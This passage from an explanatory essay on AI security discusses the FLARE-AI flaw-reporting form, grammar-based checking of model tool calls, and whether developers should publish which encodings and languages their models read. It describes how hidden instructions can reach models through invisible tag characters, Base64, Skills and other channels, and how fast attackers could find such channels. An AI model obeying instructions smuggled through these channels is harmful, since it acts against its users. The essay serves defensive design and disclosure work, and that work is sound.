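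FLARE-AI is an open-source form with six required fields and up to 30 in total. Reporters first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it on purpose, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which other questions appear. Even submitting child sexual abuse material may be illegal, so the form directs those reporters to the proper authorities. Everyone else can download the finished report or send it to many developers, security agencies and databases at once, in a format their software can read.

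Its definition of a flaw is broader than the one at DEF CON. Behaviour can qualify if it allows the violation of an "explicit or implicit policy", so a reporter doesn't have to show that it contradicts the model card. This helps with unintended channels, which the model card doesn't mention. However, somebody has to decide what the implicit policy was. Most people would agree that a chatbot shouldn't obey text its user can't see, but they might disagree about whether it should answer a harmless question in Morse code.

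Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and mode, and whether the reporter used a website, an app or a direct connection. Most existing forms record only the model's name. The missing details can change what a report finds about an input channel. For example, Claude Code and the claude.ai website differed in their protection against hidden instructions in Skills.

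The evidence for FLARE-AI so far comes from consultations and trials of early versions, in which security researchers filed reports on flaws they had already found. Longpre and colleagues did not measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, and leave that to later work.

### Checking input against a grammar

Security researchers have a stricter approach to unexpected input, called language-theoretic security, or LangSec. A "language" here is a set of allowed strings, such as all dates written like 2026-12-05. The programmer works in three steps:

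1. Define exactly which strings the program accepts.
2. Check the whole input against the definition and reject it if any part doesn't fit.
3. Only then let the rest of the program use it.

Checking a whole message before acting on it matters because a program may otherwise act on the first half before it finds an error in the second. Attackers look for inputs that a parser handles in ways its developer never planned, and combine these unplanned behaviors until they can, in effect, program the parser. LangSec researchers call such a parser a "weird machine".

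*AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (von Hippel and Miyazono, 2025) applies these ideas to AI systems, concentrating on two features. In *structured output*, a model fills in a fixed format that another program will read. In *tool use*, the model writes a command that makes a program do something, such as look up the weather or search a database. A company that routes requests to language models told von Hippel and Miyazono that 21.2% of its customers' requests involved structured output and 32.7% involved tool calls, with little overlap. By that count, roughly half of the requests had a part that somebody could check against a grammar.

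Take a weather tool that accepts a city from a fixed list and a true-or-false value for whether to include a forecast.

| Call written by the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Weather, city "Nairobi", forecast true | Accepted |
| Weather, city "Nairobi", forecast "maybe" | Rejected, because the value must be true or false |
| Weather, city "TmFpcm9iaQ==" | Rejected, because the Base64 for "Nairobi" isn't on the list |
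| Delete all records | Rejected, because no such command exists |
| Weather, city "Mombasa", forecast true | Accepted, even if the user asked about Nairobi |

This protection doesn't depend on knowing the model's input channels. A hidden instruction to delete records might reach the model in tag characters, Yoruba or a newly invented code, but the resulting command would fail the same check. Von Hippel and Miyazono give the example of a database tool that runs any query the model writes. The tool would be safer if it accepted only queries in a small predefined language, perhaps one that can read records but not delete them. If the rules are too hard to enforce, they suggest running the tool in isolation, for instance on a temporary copy of the database.

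As the last row of the table shows, a correctly formed command can still be the wrong one. An email command's grammar doesn't show whether the user wanted to send that message to that person. Allowing free text leaves another gap, because the Base64 version would pass if the weather tool accepted any string as a city.

Von Hippel and Miyazono mostly check the model's outputs. Applying their method to inputs works for narrow products, such as a form that accepts an order number and one of five complaints. It works badly for open conversation, where people expect to type whatever they like and there is very little fixed form for a grammar to describe. For example, a rule that accepts only ASCII characters would reject correctly spelled Yoruba, which needs letters such as ẹ and ṣ, and accept all of Base64, which uses only ASCII.

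### Should developers publish the list?

Developers can't publish a full inventory of everything the model understands, because users can invent new codes in a conversation. Such a list would give testers a checklist and show companies what to filter. The LangSec ideal and the allowlist both point towards it, though no one in the literature covered here appears to defend exactly that. An incomplete list presented as complete would do harm, because a company might screen the listed channels and assume it had covered everything.

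More modestly, developers could publish the channels they have tested, with the results. Anthropic's language table already does this for one kind of channel. Cattell and colleagues' "extended model cards" would document scope in more detail and could include such results. They would also expand a model's scope to include common uses that its developer hadn't foreseen, which could cover Base64, since programmers often paste it into chatbots. The drawback is that each new version needs new tests, because versions can differ. The two 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, could read quite different encodings.

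Some developers might prefer to specify behaviour that must hold in every channel and skip the list. A rule such as "text on a web page is data" covers codes that nobody has thought of yet, which no list can do. OpenAI's Model Spec comes closest to this approach in practice. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour, although OpenAI hasn't presented it as an argument against listing channels.

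Writing down such a rule doesn't ensure that models follow it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes testing individual clauses with short conversations, each with a note on what compliance means. In one, the developer tells the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. OpenAI could test whether the rule holds in every channel by sending the same conversation in Swahili, Morse code and a few random alphabets. These tests would need an inventory even if the Spec didn't, because someone would have to choose the channels and record how well the model reads each one. Without that record, OpenAI couldn't tell whether a model that replied with one haiku had followed the rule or had misread the request and complied by luck.

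The remaining option is to keep the list private because it would help attackers. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a flaw shows bad actors how to exploit it before the developer fixes it, and Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of flaws would attract attackers. Neither group concludes that developers should keep flaws secret.

The value of keeping the list secret depends on how hard the channels are to find. Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood 301 of Erziev's 4,342 Unicode encodings without a hint, so an attacker trying them in random order would need about 14 attempts on average to find one. For GPT-4o mini, which understood three, it would take about 1,100, which is still easy for a short program. Attackers can also think of Base64 without seeing a list. Without one, though, the companies that build on a model may not know what to filter, as the maker of Amp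 found with invisible tags.

Secrecy makes more sense for a specific weakness that the developer can fix soon. Software companies already handle such weaknesses through coordinated disclosure, where the finder tells the company first and waits a reasonable time before telling the public. Another option is the EU form's approach of giving regulators and downstream companies different information.

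The best arrangement is probably a general rule of behaviour in the specification and a separate document listing the measured channels, which the developer updates for each version. The rule sets the expected behaviour in any channel, and the measurements show which channels the developer has checked. The developer could publish figures on how well a model reads harmless messages, since they carry little risk. If a channel produces harmful answers much more often than English does, the developer could share that result with regulators and downstream companies first and publish it after a fix.

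### A sample entry

Here is what an entry might look like, for an imaginary model with invented figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Example Model 2.1, no tools, reasoning switched off |
| Channel | English text in standard Base64, up to 100 words |
| Origin | Not designed, found in testing |
| Support | Supported for questions and documents, but not for passwords or other text that must be exact |
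| Harmless questions | 300 sent: 285 answered correctly, 3 understood but declined, 12 misread |
| Comprehension | 96% (95% confidence interval: 93% to 98%) |
| Random strings of 100 characters | 210 of 300 decoded exactly (70%) |
| Harmful requests | 300 sent: 291 refused, 3 answered, 6 misread |
| Same harmful requests in plain English | 300 sent: 297 refused, 3 answered, none misread |
| Required behaviour | Same rules as in plain English. Encoded text in files and web pages is data |
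| Not tested | Other languages in Base64, text encoded twice, longer messages |

The comprehension figure includes the three questions the model understood but declined. Of the 294 harmful requests it understood, it answered three, or about 1%, the same rate as in English. With so few cases, the true rate could be nearly 3%.

"Origin" and "Support" are separate because listing a channel changes its status. Once the developer documents Base64, it is no longer an unintended channel, and customers may start to rely on it. The developer therefore has to say whether it promises to keep the channel working. For invisible tags, it might write "Understood by the model, not supported, removed before input reaches it".

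An entry for a family of codes would give the family's rule in the "Channel" row and add the number of randomly chosen codes the developer tested.

Outsiders could also use the entry to judge whether they had found a flaw. Suppose a customer sends 50 similar harmless questions in Base64 and the model misreads one. At a comprehension rate of 96%, the model would misread at least one of the 50 questions 87% of the time, so a single misreading isn't worth reporting. It would misread eight or more less than 0.1% of the time, and only about 2% of the time even if the true rate were 93%, the bottom of the interval. Eight misreadings would therefore be good evidence that the entry was wrong, that the model had changed, or that these questions were harder than the ones the developer had tested.
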